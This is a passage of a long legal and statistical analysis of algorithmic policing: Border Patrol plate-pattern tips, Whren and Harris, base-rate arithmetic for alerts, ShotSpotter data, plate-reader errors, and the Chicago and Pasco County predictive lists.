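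Schott's dashboard camera footage showed that he had stayed in his lane. The Institute for Justice's *Original Complaint for Declaratory, Injunctive, and Retrospective Relief* (2023), which the libertarian law firm filed for him that June, named two deputies, the sheriff and the county as defendants. It accused the county of a policy and custom of using traffic stops to search drivers without any reason to suspect them. Schott needed that allegation to hold the county itself liable under Section 1983.

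On September 28, 2026, after about three hours of deliberation, a federal jury found Bexar County liable and awarded Schott $76, apparently a dollar for each minute of the stop. Putman (2026) writes in *Federal jury finds Texas county liable in surveillance-linked traffic stop case* that the verdict centered on evidence that the violation never happened and that the stop resulted from a county policy or custom.

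The jury awarded Schott damages but did not strike down the sheriff's program, although his lawyers and several headlines said it had. Its finding may help him obtain the court order that his complaint also requested. Fox (2026), in *Seventy-Six Minutes and a Dog That Creates Probable Cause*, calls the verdict "an indictment of the modern mass surveillance dragnet", but legally it was narrower. The Border Patrol was not a defendant, and the county would probably have had a much better case, at least on the initial stop, if Schott's tires had touched the line.

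### How often the tips are right

Nobody outside the government knows how many drivers the program has flagged or what share of them were carrying anything illegal. The available claims come from three people. A former agent who worked on pattern detection in California told the AP that the program found contraband 85 percent of the time once he had learned to recognize suspicious patterns. A former official from a different sector said he was unaware of any successful seizure based only on plate patterns. After the search of Schott's truck found nothing illegal, Babb said that "nine times out of 10, this is what happens".

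The first two claims can both be true. If the California agent checked each flag against other information and asked for a stop only when all of it supported the flag, he could have had a high success rate even if the plate pattern alone contributed little to it. His figure also excludes the period when he was still learning, and he did not say how many stops it covered.

Schott's lawyers took Babb's remark to mean that the sheriff's office finds nothing suspicious in most of its searches. Taken literally, the remark implies a hit rate of about 10 percent, compared with the California agent's figure of 85 percent. But Babb made the remark offhand, and he may have been thinking of all his searches rather than only those that began with a federal tip. It still deserves some weight because he had good reason to defend the search when he said it.

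Official figures might not settle the question either, because officers can report failed searches as successful. According to Charles, the deputies wrote that they had found trace amounts of drugs in Schott's truck, but their body-camera footage showed no such evidence. An analyst working from the written reports would count that search as a hit. Gutierrez Lugo's arrest might also look like a success in a tally of arrests or seized cash, even though prosecutors later dropped everything. To produce a reliable figure, the agency would have to record every flag, including those that led to no stop, and track each stop to the end of any case.

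### The same analysis for sale

Local police can also buy software that analyzes travel patterns. Forbes reported in 2023 that police in Westchester County, New York, had stopped a driver named David Zayas in March 2022. The county used a system from Rekor, an AI company, to search a database of 1.6 billion license plate records that cameras around the state had collected over two years. According to prosecutors, the records showed that between October 2020 and August 2021 he made nine trips from Massachusetts to different parts of New York, with conspicuously short stays and on routes that drug traffickers used. Police searched the car and found 112 grams of crack cocaine, a pistol and $34,000 in cash.

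Zayas's lawyer, Ben Gold, challenged the evidence, arguing that such a large surveillance network invaded a reasonable expectation of privacy and that officers could use it as they pleased without a judge's oversight. Zayas pleaded guilty to a drug trafficking charge about a year after the stop, so no appeals court decided whether the analysis was a search.

His guilt is little evidence that the method is accurate. The home-care worker would also fit a pattern of nine trips with short stays, because she or he makes that many in under four months. To learn how useful the pattern is, someone would have to count how many other cars in the 1.6 billion records fitted it, and the prosecution had no reason to do that.

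Flock appears to have moved in the same direction. In a July 2025 post for the ACLU, Jay Stanley described Multi-State Insights, a feature that Flock said would alert police when "suspect vehicles" had turned up in several states, to help uncover trafficking and organized theft. Flock also advertised tools to find cars that often travel together and detect "patterns of suspicious activity" across cities and states. Stanley objected that the company had gone from helping police look up a car they were interested in to deciding which cars should interest them.

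Stanley's reading depends partly on what Flock means by a suspect vehicle. If police have already listed the car, the alert resembles the one in *Porter*, where officers were looking for a man wanted for assault. If the software picks out the car because it has crossed state lines, Flock is selling a tool that generates suspicion. The phrase about patterns of suspicious activity suggests the second meaning. The Border Patrol took about a decade to build its program, but a small-town department could get something similar through its existing camera contract.

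### Whren and the traffic violation

The main obstacle for a driver who challenges one of these stops is *Whren v. United States* (1996). Plainclothes officers in an unmarked car were patrolling an area of Washington, D.C., known for drugs when they saw two young men in a Pathfinder stopped at a stop sign for more than 20 seconds. When the officers turned around to approach, the Pathfinder turned suddenly without signaling and sped off. The officers caught up, and one of them saw bags of crack cocaine in the hands of the passenger, Michael Whren.

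Whren argued that traffic rules are so numerous that almost nobody can obey them all, so police can use them to stop anyone. He wanted judges to ask whether a reasonable officer would have made the stop for the reason given. The test was plausible in his case because the department's rules generally barred plainclothes officers in unmarked cars from making ordinary traffic stops. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected the test. Justice Scalia wrote that an officer's intentions "play no role" when he has probable cause to believe that the driver broke a traffic law. Scalia also knew of no principle that would let judges decide when a traffic code had become so broad that a violation no longer justified a stop.

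Babb testified that the "beautiful thing" about the Texas Traffic Code is that it offers thousands of reasons to stop a vehicle.

Under *Whren*, an officer who sees a driver speeding has grounds to stop her, and his reason for watching her doesn't matter. A defendant could argue that a federal program to send police after thousands of drivers is different, because *Whren* involved officers acting on a hunch about one car. The Court did judge the Indianapolis drug checkpoints in *Edmond* by the purpose of the whole program, but only because police there stopped drivers without suspecting them of anything, unlike an officer who stops a driver for speeding.

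A stop can also be lawful when the driver has not broken the law. In *Heien v. North Carolina* (2014), the Court upheld a stop for a single broken brake light because the officer's mistake about the law was reasonable, although a state court later decided that the law required only one working light. This explains why Schott's complaint alleged both that he did not cross the line and that no reasonable officer in Babb's position could have thought he had.

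### Acting on another agency's suspicion

Police can also defend a stop by relying on what another agency knows. In *United States v. Hensley* (1985), an informant told police in St. Bernard, Ohio, that Thomas Hensley had driven the getaway car in a tavern robbery. They sent other departments a flyer saying they wanted him for questioning. Officers in Covington, Kentucky, stopped him because of the flyer, without knowing the evidence behind it, and found guns in the car. The Supreme Court unanimously upheld the stop. It reasoned that police could not work efficiently if each officer had to check the evidence behind every request from another department.

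Under the decision, the stop is lawful only if the department that issued the flyer had reasonable suspicion at the time. Otherwise the stop violates the Fourth Amendment, even if the officers relied on the flyer reasonably. A prosecutor defending Schott's stop with the tip would therefore have had to show what "Kiki" knew and why it suggested a crime. An overnight trip, a hotel and a female companion would make a weak case, even though *Arvizu* requires judges to weigh such facts together and *Brignoni-Ponce* lets them consider an agent's experience.

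Under *Hensley*, the government has to defend its pattern analysis only when it needs the analysis to justify a stop. Prosecutors can usually avoid this, because if the officer saw a traffic violation, *Whren* is enough to justify the stop and nobody has to mention the tip.

### Keeping the tip out of court

The agencies also try to hide the surveillance behind these stops. Babb testified that in reports on whisper stops he usually wrote "subsequent to prior knowledge", a phrase that indicates a tip from another agency without describing it. He had deleted the Northwest Highway chat from his phone, and Schott's lawyers recovered only some of the messages. Former officials told the AP that the Border Patrol had tried to keep its plate readers out of police reports and court documents, and had even proposed dropping charges rather than reveal details.

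In a related practice that they call parallel construction, investigators receive a lead from a secret source and then build a second trail of evidence that appears to start somewhere else. Reuters reported in 2013 that a DEA unit was passing on intelligence from sources that included the National Security Agency, and that its agents had instructions to "recreate" the trail to hide where the lead came from. Gizmodo compared this practice to Olson's case, where the official reason for the stop was the obstructed plate. Jake Laperruque, a privacy advocate at the Center for Democracy & Technology, objected in 404 Media's report that the government cannot manufacture real probable cause. That is true of a search for drugs, but if Olson's plate was obstructed, police had real probable cause for a traffic stop.

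Concealment matters most for the argument that the analysis was itself a search, because a defendant who doesn't know that software analyzed a month of her travel cannot ask a judge to rule on it. Her lawyer can request the government's records, but courts disagree about whether prosecutors must volunteer evidence that would help only with a motion to suppress. The government can also claim a privilege for sensitive police techniques. The prosecutor may not know about the tip either, if the deputy left it out of his report.

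### What a defendant can still argue

A driver's simplest argument is that the traffic violation did not happen. Schott won that way. A driver without her own camera can ask for the officer's footage, though it may not show what he saw before he switched on his lights.

A stronger argument in many cases is that the stop lasted too long under *Rodriguez*. Whisper stops tend to run long because their purpose is to search the car. If the officer saw nothing suspicious during the stop, the prosecutor has to rely on the tip to justify the delay. *Hensley* then applies, and the defendant can ask what the analyst saw, what the software counted as abnormal and how many other drivers it had flagged. A prosecutor might prefer to lose the evidence rather than answer. The argument does not help people who agreed to the search, as Gutierrez Lugo did, unless they consented after the stop should have ended.

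Judge Hill's ruling in *Kyle* supports the further argument that police searched the driver when an analyst looked through her travel history. A defendant would then have to connect that search to the drugs in the trunk, and the prosecutor would say that the traffic violation was an independent reason for the stop. In *Murray v. United States* (1988), the Supreme Court allowed evidence from an independent source but said that a source is not independent if an unlawful search prompted the police to pursue it. By that reasoning, a whisper stop is open to challenge because the deputy was waiting beside the highway only because of the tip. Prosecutors would answer that the driver's violation broke the connection between the search and the drugs. Courts have accepted that argument when a suspect commits a serious new crime, such as attacking an officer, but it is harder to apply to a minor violation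 such as a dangling air freshener.

In Texas, where police stopped Schott and Gutierrez Lugo, the Fifth Circuit's decision in *Porter* is an obstacle to this argument because it held that using plate readers was not a search of the defendant. The court may reconsider. Runnels (2026, *Texas robbery conviction challenged over Flock camera search*) reports that defense lawyers have asked the court to void an armed-robbery conviction because police searched Flock's cameras without a warrant.

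After *Whren*, a defendant can still claim under the Equal Protection Clause that police chose her because of her race. She would have to prove that someone intended to discriminate. The criteria's effect on Latino drivers would not be enough, even if short trips to the border are much more common among Latino families.

State constitutions can offer more protection than *Whren* does. In *State v. Ladson* (1999), Washington State officers on a gang patrol recognized a driver who, according to street rumor, dealt drugs. They followed him until they found a legal reason to stop him, a registration that had expired five days earlier. The Washington Supreme Court held that the state constitution forbids such pretextual stops and excluded the drugs and gun the officers found. The court later allowed stops that also have a genuine traffic purpose, but a trooper who went looking for a particular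 car because a federal analyst named it would have difficulty proving one. The Border Patrol's Spokane Sector, which has a targeting team, includes eastern Washington. If state troopers there make a stop like Olson's in Montana, a defendant in state court can challenge it without proving that the analysis was a search.

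## How reliable an alert must be: Florida v. Harris and the arithmetic of rare crimes

When a prosecutor defends a stop that software prompted, the defense will want to know how often the software's alerts are right. A vendor might truthfully say that its program catches 90 percent of drug couriers and wrongly flags 1 percent of innocent drivers. Even so, nearly everyone the program flags may be innocent, because couriers are rare.

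### Ninety couriers and 9,999 other drivers

Suppose police run the program on 1,000,000 cars, of which 100 carry contraband. The base rate, meaning the share of the screened population that is involved in the crime, is one in 10,000. The program flags 90 of the 100. It also flags 1 percent of the other 999,900 cars, which is 9,999. If officers stop every flagged car, they will stop 10,089 cars and find contraband in 90. The hit rate, meaning the share of flagged cars that are involved, is about 0.9 percent.

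The 1 percent is the chance that an innocent driver gets flagged. It is easy to confuse this with the chance that a flagged driver is innocent, which is over 99 percent.

Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in light of new evidence, gives the same answer. It is simplest in odds:

odds of guilt after the flag = odds before the flag × (*s* ÷ *f*)

Here *s* is the share of guilty cars that the program flags, and *f* is the false positive rate, the share of innocent cars that it flags. The odds of guilt before a flag are 100 to 999,900, or 1 to 9,999. Dividing 0.90 by 0.01 gives 90, so a flag makes the odds 90 times higher. Because guilty cars are so rare, that raises the odds only to 90 to 9,999, or about 1 to 111.

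| Cars with contraband, per million | False positive rate | True flags | False flags | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| 100 | 0.081% | 90 | 810 | 10% |
| 100 | 0.018% | 90 | 180 | 33% |
| 10,000 | 1% | 9,000 | 9,900 | 48% |

Even if the program caught all 100 couriers, the hit rate would be only 1 percent. To reach 10 percent, the vendor would have to cut the false positive rate by a factor of twelve, to about 0.08 percent. A former Border Patrol agent claimed an 85 percent success rate. If his method caught as many couriers as the program does, that rate would mean it flagged only about 16 innocent drivers in the million.

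The bottom row shows the same program on a road where one car in 100 is guilty. That base rate may be realistic if police count any drugs at all, since officers at the Indianapolis checkpoints in *Edmond* made a drug arrest in roughly one car out of 20. But a department that counts a passenger's marijuana can report a good hit rate for software that has found hardly any couriers.

An officer can also add his own evidence. After a flag in the original example, he would need to see something about twelve times more common among couriers than among innocent drivers to raise the probability to 10 percent. Nervousness is unlikely to be enough, since many innocent people are nervous when police pull them over. The new evidence must also be independent of the flag. When the home-care worker drives north again in two weeks, the program will flag her again, but the second flag adds almost nothing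 because visits to her brother caused both.

### Why courts do not set a percentage

Judges have declined to say whether 10 percent is enough for a stop. In *Florida v. Harris* (2013), a Supreme Court case about a drug-sniffing dog, Justice Kagan repeated an earlier statement that probable cause cannot be reduced to "precise definition or quantification". In *United States v. Rickmon* (2020), a case about gunshot sensors, the Seventh Circuit described reasonable suspicion as "considerably less" than a preponderance of the evidence (more likely than not). Bambauer's *Hassle* reports a rough estimate of one in three for probable cause.

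This reluctance is reasonable, because officers on the street cannot calculate probabilities and in most cases nobody has the data. But it also allows a judge to approve an alert without asking whether its hit rate is closer to 1 percent or 48 percent. Few judges would call 0.9 percent a fair probability if they saw the number, which is lower than even the arrest rate at the Michigan checkpoint in *Sitz*.

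### Aldo and the door handle

In June 2006 William Wheetley, a sheriff's officer in Liberty County, Florida, stopped Clayton Harris's truck for an expired license plate. Harris was shaking and breathing fast, had an open beer and refused a search. Wheetley walked his dog, Aldo, around the truck, and Aldo alerted at the driver's door handle. Wheetley searched the truck and found 200 pseudoephedrine pills, 8,000 matches and other ingredients for making methamphetamine, but none of the drugs Aldo was trained to find. While Harris was out on bail, Wheetley stopped him again. Aldo alerted at the same handle, but Wheetley found nothing of interest.

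Wheetley had kept records only of alerts that led to arrests. The Florida Supreme Court ruled against the state because nobody could tell from these records how often Aldo had alerted when there were no drugs. It required the state to produce the dog's field records in every case, including unverified alerts, along with proof of training and certification.

The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously reversed. Kagan objected to a rigid checklist, which a rookie dog could never satisfy. She also thought field records were poor evidence of a dog's reliability. If a dog misses drugs in a car, the officer does not search and never learns of the mistake. If a dog alerts and the officer finds nothing, the drugs may have been well hidden, or the dog may have smelled drugs that had been there earlier. Wheetley believed that Harris, who regularly cooked and used methamphetamine, had left the odor on the handle.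 In a controlled test, the testers know where the drugs are, so they can tell whether the dog is right.

A court may therefore presume that an alert gives probable cause if a genuine organization has certified the dog after such a test, or if the dog has recently completed a training program that tested it. The defendant can attack the test as lax, question the handler, call experts and argue that the handler cued the dog. Kagan acknowledged that the dog's history in the field "may sometimes be relevant".

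### What Harris means for software

A vendor's laboratory test measures how often a program flags the guilty and the innocent, but the program's hit rate on the road also depends on the base rate. A police department could still argue that such a test should be enough for software too. Suppose a tester fills a yard with 100 loaded cars and 100 empty ones. The program in the worked example would flag 90 loaded cars and one empty one, so 99 percent of its flags would be right. On the highway, where loaded cars are much rarer, less than 1 percent of the same program's flags are right.

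Kagan did not discuss this problem, and it mattered less in her case. Wheetley brought out Aldo after stopping a driver who could not sit still, so the dog was not sniffing a car picked at random from a million. *Harris* is therefore a weak precedent for an alert that comes before police have any other reason to look at someone.

Testing travel-pattern software would also be much harder than testing a dog. Nobody can hide known couriers in a month of ordinary traffic. A vendor could use the records of convicted couriers, but those are the couriers police already know how to catch. To be 95 percent confident that the false positive rate is below 0.08 percent, a tester would also have to run about 3,700 innocent cars through the program without one false flag.

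Kagan's reasons for distrusting field records carry less weight for software. A program can log every flag automatically, so a department has little excuse for keeping only the successes, as Wheetley did. Couriers the program misses do not affect its hit rate, which covers only the drivers it flagged. A vendor could adapt her point about lingering odor by saying that a flagged driver with an empty trunk had already made the delivery. A judge should be wary of that excuse because it would turn every false flag into a possible success. The program also detected only a trip, whereas a dog that smells old methamphetamine has detected the drug itself.

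Under *Harris*, a judge may give field data a lot of weight but may not require it in every case. Kagan's later concurrence in *Glover* supports this reading because it would let defendants ask about success rates.

### Fifty thousand gunshot alerts in Chicago

Chicago has published some of the best field data on any police alert. The data cover ShotSpotter, a network of microphones whose software picks out sounds that resemble gunfire and estimates where they came from. A company employee listens to the recording and decides whether to alert the police. Unlike travel-pattern software, ShotSpotter reports a particular crime that has supposedly just happened, but it does not identify a suspect.

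The Chicago Office of Inspector General's *The Chicago Police Department's Use of ShotSpotter Technology* (2021) examines every alert from January 2020 to May 2021 that the company confirmed and the city sent police to. It uses event numbers to match the alerts with their recorded outcomes and with officers' reports of stops. Police responded to 50,176 alerts. The records gave an outcome for 41,830, and 4,556 of those listed a crime that probably involved a gun, which is 10.9 percent of the alerts with a known outcome and 9.1 percent of all alerts.

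The figure is the share of alerts after which police documented a gun crime, so it is closer to a minimum for the share that were accurate. The other nine in ten were not necessarily false, because a shooter can leave before police arrive and officers can miss the shell casings. An analysis by the MacArthur Justice Center, a legal group that opposed the city's reliance on the alerts in court, found a similar pattern, with no criminal case report after 85.6 percent of responses.

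The inspector general could match only 1,056 alerts, about 2 percent, to a documented stop. Officers stopped 1,740 people after those alerts. They patted down at least one person in 825 cases and recovered a gun in 152, or 14 percent of the matched alerts. Since they often stopped several people at once, the share of people stopped who had a gun was probably lower. These figures miss stops that officers filed under a different event number.

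Analysts also read a sample of 72 other stop reports that contained the word "spotter." In 10 of them, officers cited how often alerts occurred in the area, rather than any particular alert, as a reason for a stop or for how they conducted it. In one, a man crossing the street had given the officers the middle finger and had something heavy in his hoodie pocket. The officers patted him down, partly because of "many Shot Spotter alerts" nearby, and found no weapon.

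Under that reasoning, every unconfirmed alert counts against the people who live near it. Chicago had installed the sensors in only 12 police districts, so residents elsewhere could not come under suspicion this way, no matter how many shots people fired there. Software that scores drivers could have the same effect if officers treated a road as suspicious because the program had flagged many cars on it.

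### The only car on North Ellis Street

Police cannot tell from a gunshot alert alone whom to stop, even if the alert is correct. At 4:40 a.m. on July 29, 2018, ShotSpotter reported two gunshots on North Ellis Street in Peoria, Illinois, and then three more. Officer Travis Ellefritz drove there and heard a dispatcher say that cars were leaving and a Black man had run off. About five and a half minutes after the first alert, Ellefritz saw one car coming toward him on the short dead-end street and stopped it. The passenger, Terrill Rickmon, had a bullet wound in his leg and a handgun under his seat. His criminal record barred him from having a gun, and the judge sentenced him to 75 months.

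The Seventh Circuit upheld the stop by two votes to one. The majority compared ShotSpotter to an anonymous tipster and doubted that a single alert would amount to reasonable suspicion. But it found reasonable suspicion here because 911 calls had confirmed the shooting, the crime was dangerous, the car was close to the scene within minutes, nobody else was on the road, and Ellefritz knew the area had a history of gunfire.

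Peoria had no records showing how often its alerts were wrong. The court still left the system's reliability for another case, citing *Harris* and noting that Rickmon could have pressed the point when he cross-examined the police witness. This is a practical drawback of *Harris* for defendants, because a department that keeps no error records leaves them little to use in cross-examination.

Chief Judge Diane Wood, dissenting, thought that nothing distinguished the car from any other. Ellefritz had admitted that he would have stopped any car on the street. The shooter could have run into a house, and people drive to early shifts even on Sundays. Nobody had suggested that Rickmon was the shooter, and his wound made him look more like a victim.

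Wood has the stronger argument about the shooter, but the majority's case is stronger if the stop was partly to find witnesses, as the trial judge had thought. A known shooting and an empty street had narrowed the possible suspects to a few dozen people at most. In the home-care worker's case, no shooting had narrowed the pool, and police picked her out of a million drivers.

The majority also reasoned that police need less corroboration in an emergency. Three justices of Wisconsin's highest court went further, according to the Wisconsin State Public Defender's *SCOW addresses use of ShotSpotter alert in assessing reasonableness of Terry stop* (2022), and would require less suspicion the graver the suspected crime. That rule makes sense when police know a shooting has happened, but it would be dangerous for software that screens the public. The gravest crimes are usually also the rarest,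 so judges would be lowering the standard where the hit rate is likely to be worst. The law review article *Bang!* criticizes *Rickmon* as one of the cases in which judges deferred to police because the officer's hunch had proved correct, although *Harris* bars judges from reasoning in hindsight.

### Misread plates and stale lists

In the worked example, the program reads every plate correctly and still flags 9,999 innocent drivers. Cameras can also misread plates. In February 2026, a Flock camera in Sherwood, Arkansas, misread one digit, and officers held a couple at gunpoint while their six-week-old baby sat alone in the back of the car. The case appears in *Dozens of Innocent Motorists Have Been Pulled Over, Detained at Gunpoint* (2026), by the Institute for Justice, a law firm that represents drivers suing over plate readers. The firm searched news stories and court records and found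 at least 27 mistaken stops, detentions or arrests since 2018. Its list later grew to 36. In nearly two-thirds of the original 27, officers pointed guns before they discovered the mistake.

The list probably misses some mistakes, and it can't be used to calculate an error rate because nobody knows how many stops the cameras prompted. It is more useful for showing causes. About a third of the mistakes came from the machine. In the rest, people typed in the wrong plate, forgot to remove a recovered car from a list or misunderstood the results.

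Some local figures report errors as a share of all alerts. In Roseville, California, Flock sent police 1,427 alerts over two years, and the cameras had misread the plate in 71 percent of them. Flock says its cameras capture 93 percent of plates accurately. Both figures can be true because very few passing cars are on a wanted list. Even if a misread plate only occasionally matches one on the list, those accidental matches can outnumber the real ones.

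A Los Angeles review found errors in the lists that cameras check plates against. The LAPD Office of the Inspector General's *Review of the Department's ALPR System and Use in the Field* (2026) covers August and September 2025, when the department's cameras read 210.6 million plates. Officers recorded 337 alerts from in-car cameras that led to stolen cars and 161 where the camera had read the plate correctly but the car was not stolen, so about 32 percent of those 498 alerts were wrong. 404 Media's *LAPD Regularly Pulled Over Innocent People* reports that the lists were often out of date, so police were sometimes investigating a stolen car's rightful owner. The department blamed delays by other agencies and by owners in clearing plates. 404 Media's headline may overstate the harm, because the review counts investigations and does not establish that officers pulled over all 161 drivers.

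An officer can usually catch a misread by comparing the photograph with the plate, and can often catch a stale entry by checking with the agency that made it. He has no comparable check for the home-care worker, because all eleven readings of her car are correct and the mistake is in what the program inferred from them.

A San Diego case falls somewhere in between. Police looking for a red Alfa Romeo after an attempted carjacking had no plate number, so they searched Flock by the car's appearance. According to Times of San Diego, a witness had also picked out a passenger named Parra at a curbside lineup. But the camera had placed the car five miles from the crime when it happened. Parra spent nearly a month in jail. The search had found a red Alfa Romeo, as the officers asked, but they seem to have assumed it was the only one.

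### When police keep evidence from a mistaken arrest

Prosecutors can sometimes use evidence that police found because of a database mistake, as the Supreme Court held in *Herring v. United States* (2009). An investigator in Coffee County, Alabama, asked whether there was a warrant for Bennie Dean Herring, who had come to collect something from his impounded truck. A clerk in the next county found one in her computer database. Officers arrested Herring and found methamphetamine and a pistol. Within fifteen minutes, the clerk learned that a court had recalled the warrant five months earlier and nobody had updated the database.

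Both sides agreed that the arrest was unconstitutional, but the Court allowed the evidence by five votes to four. Chief Justice Roberts reasoned that suppression is justified only if it deters police misconduct enough to outweigh the harm of excluding evidence, and that one careless bookkeeping error did not meet that test. He said the result would differ if police had been reckless in maintaining their records or had knowingly made false entries, and he distinguished isolated negligence from "systemic error". Justice Ginsburg, dissenting, warned that mistakes in large, linked databases threaten everybody's liberty, and that the ruling would most harm innocent people who had nothing to suppress.

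A defendant whom police stopped because of a stale plate entry would therefore need evidence of a pattern. The Los Angeles review would help, since 161 wrong alerts in two months look more like a systemic problem than one missed telephone call does. Most cities have no such review. A department that never counts its errors can more easily call each one isolated, although Roberts thought his rule would not encourage departments to keep their officers ignorant.

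*Herring* is a poor fit for false flags that result from a low base rate. When a program flags 9,999 innocent drivers, it is working as designed, and nobody has made a bookkeeping error. If a department knows the hit rate is under 1 percent and sends officers out anyway, a defendant can plausibly call that reckless. A department that relied in good faith on the vendor's claims would have a better defense.

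### Counting the innocent people stopped

Bambauer proposes that courts also consider the "hassle" rate, the chance that police will stop or search an innocent member of the relevant population, because the hit rate does not measure how many innocent people a program affects. If officers act on every flag, the hassle rate equals the false positive rate. In the worked example it is 1 percent whether one driver in 10,000 or one in 100 is guilty. On the road with more guilty drivers, the 48 percent hit rate exceeds the usual estimate for probable cause, but police still stop 9,900 innocent people for every million drivers.

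Bambauer imagines an officer who asks for a warrant to search every dormitory room at Harvard because a sound study has found drugs in 60 percent of them. She objects that about 2,400 of the 6,000 residents would be searched although they had no drugs. Most lawyers would object instead that the study contains no information about any particular student, but Bambauer rejects this objection because officers always generalize. Traditional policing kept the number of innocent people searched low by accident, because tips are rare and following people takes time, but software removes those limits.

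Bambauer's solution is to let police act on only a random portion of the alerts. According to Slobogin's Jotwell review, she would approve a warrant for ten Harvard rooms chosen by a random number generator. Random selection would also reach wealthy neighborhoods that police now mostly leave alone. But it reduces hassle without changing the hit rate, so it would not fix the program in the original example. If police in that example stopped one flagged car in a hundred, they would stop about 101 cars and find contraband in one.

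Bambauer also rejects an idea she attributes to the legal scholar Bernard Harcourt, that suspicion should run from a known crime to a suspect, not from a suspect to a crime. This is close to requiring a predicate, and she thinks it would limit investigations too much to be practical. But a predicate would achieve much of what she wants from the hassle rate. A search that begins with one robbery can affect only people connected with that place and time, and a judge can enforce the limit without statistics, which police often don't have.

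Her measure also depends heavily on the choice of population. Chicago could report a low hassle rate for gunshot alerts by dividing the number of innocent people stopped by the number of residents in the whole city, even though most of the stops happen in districts with sensors. An average also doesn't show how often the same people are stopped. A rate of 1 percent could mean that every driver has a small chance of being stopped, or that the same home-care workers, delivery drivers and divorced parents are stopped every month. Judges would need the rate for the groups most affected, and some way to count repeat stops.

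Another objection is that the Fourth Amendment also protects the guilty. Slobogin (2025), writing about law professor Sherry Colb's work, points out that the Supreme Court has always let guilty people contest unreasonable searches. Kyle won even though she had 91 pounds of methamphetamine in her car. A test based only on stops and searches of innocent people would also ignore the software's examination of a million drivers' travel before any stop.

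Bambauer herself identifies a danger that neither rate would reveal. *Filtered Dragnets and the Anti-Authoritarian Fourth Amendment* (2024) considers searches that start from the details of a crime and give police no information until the search has very likely found the person responsible. Such tools would have high hit rates and cause little hassle, but she warns that they endanger society because they detect crime too well. The Texas Traffic Code contains thousands of reasons to stop a car, so a program that detected every violation without error could give police a lawful reason to stop almost anyone they chose.

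## Lists of people predicted to offend: Chicago and Pasco County

The sheriff's office in Pasco County, Florida, north of Tampa, kept a list of people it expected to commit more crimes. Deputies repeatedly visited Tammy Heilman because her son was on it. According to her lawsuit, they cited her for keeping chickens, for missing mailbox numbers and for a cinderblock in her front yard, using the county code much as Texas deputies use the traffic code. Chicago's police had kept a much larger list since 2012. Both departments scored people instead of trips, mostly from their own arrest and crime records, and officers could visit someone with a high score even when nothing linked that person to a new crime.

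### Chicago's Strategic Subject List

The Chicago Office of Inspector General's *Advisory Concerning the Chicago Police Department's Predictive Risk Models* (2020) gives the fullest account of the program. Researchers at the Illinois Institute of Technology built six versions of a statistical model, and the city received $3.8 million in federal grants for the work. The model estimated each person's chance of becoming a "party to violence", meaning the victim or the offender in a shooting, within the next 18 months. Police sent the researchers records without names, then matched the results back to people.

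The first version of Chicago's list relied on links between people whom police had arrested together. Version 5, the last called the Strategic Subject List, used eight facts about each person. These included how often they had been shot or seriously assaulted, their arrests for violence, weapons and drugs, whether police had recorded them as a gang member, and their age at their latest arrest, with younger people scoring higher.

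Chicago scored everyone whom police had arrested in the previous four years, which came to 399,412 people by July 2018. That could include a driver arrested for speeding, but not a gunshot victim with no arrests, because police had no identification number for victims. The home-care worker has no arrests, so Chicago would not have scored her. But one mistaken arrest after a plate alert would have given her a score, since the model counted arrests that never led to a conviction.

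The model predicted victims and offenders together, so an officer could not tell from a high score whether a person was likely to shoot someone or be shot. That makes the score poor evidence for a stop.

Police had planned to warn people at high risk and refer them to social services. But district commanders could also use the score to help choose people for a tougher prosecution program, and from March 2015 officers wrote scores into arrest reports. Someone who had been warned could face harsher charges if police arrested him again.

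### What the evaluators found

Three researchers at the RAND Corporation, a policy research organization, carried out the only independent evaluation of the list in use. In *Predictions put into practice*, Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood (2016) studied the 2013 pilot, when the list held 426 people. They projected the city's homicide trend from past figures and checked whether homicides departed from it after the pilot began. To study the effect on individuals, they used propensity-score matching, which estimates each person's chance of being listed from known characteristics and then compares listed people with unlisted people whose chance was similar. They compared the two groups on five measures of gun violence and also interviewed police.

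The pilot had no detectable effect on homicides. MeriTalk, a government technology news site, quotes the finding that listed people were neither more nor less likely than the comparison group to become victims of a shooting or homicide. But they were more likely to be arrested for a shooting. If the matching worked, the two groups were about equally likely to shoot someone, and the extra arrests came from police looking at listed people first. Matching can only account for differences that appear in the records, though, so the list may also have included some people who really were more dangerous.

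According to slides about the study from the National Academies, only three of the city's 405 homicide victims were on the list. Three deaths among the 426 people listed is one in 142, compared with about one in 6,700 for Chicago's 2.7 million residents. Listed people were nearly fifty times as likely to be killed as the average resident, yet the list missed 99 percent of the victims, and more than 99 percent of the people on it were not killed. Homicide victims, like drug couriers, are so rare that even a strong statistical signal identifies few of them.

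In an article reposted by the AI Incident Database, one of the evaluators later wrote that the program "didn't work." The police offered the 426 people no services and instead increased surveillance and arrests.

The Chicago Police Department (2016) objected that the study covered only the first version and its first few months, and tested how officers used the predictions, not how accurate they were. It was right about the version and accuracy, but according to the evaluator's article in the AI Incident Database, the study looked at gun violence over the program's first year and found no perceptible change. The department said that it now used version 5, which was more than three times as accurate, and that "repeated quantitative evaluations" had confirmed the model. The inspector general later found that neither the department nor RAND had evaluated versions 2 through 5. The department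 had stopped updating the scores in August 2016, the month of its reply, and did not replace them until January 2019.

The inspector general also found errors in the underlying data. Some people were recorded as committing crimes after their dates of death, and others as having more weapons incidents in the past four years than in the past ten. These errors affected a small share of the people scored, and officers' misunderstandings of the list may have mattered more. One district commander estimated that 95 percent of the people with scores were gang members or associates, but police had confirmed 16.3 percent as members. Senior staff said that no outside agency could see the scores, but the department had shared them with the county sheriff, the mayor's office and prosecutors.

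Chicago shut the program down on November 1, 2019, a month after the federal grant period ended. When the department told the inspector general of its plans that August, it still had not obtained the algorithm from the researchers who ran it. No court had ruled that the scoring was unlawful.

### Pasco County's points

Pasco's method was simple enough to work out by hand. Under the Pasco Sheriff's Office's *Intelligence-Led Policing Manual* (2018), a person of any age became eligible after two arrests for certain offenses, mainly burglary, vehicle theft and violent crime. Analysts then added up points for the previous three years:

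| Event | Points |
|---|---|
| Arrest for homicide or for a violent crime with a gun | 5 |
| Arrest for other violent crime the office focused on, or for burglary or vehicle theft involving a gun or aggravating facts | 4 |
| Arrest for burglary or vehicle theft | 3 |
| Arrest for grand theft or most drug offenses | 2 |
| Arrest for anything else | 1 |
| Suspicion without arrest, for any offense worth 2 or more | Half the points |

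Pasco County's scoring system gave a person nine points for three burglary arrests, or for two burglary arrests and two more burglaries in which the person was only a suspect. Analysts raised the scores of people who had missed court dates, violated probation or belonged to a gang, and of people who repeatedly appeared in crime reports as victims or witnesses, or because they had called the police. After a review of individual cases, the 100 highest scorers were labeled "prolific offenders".

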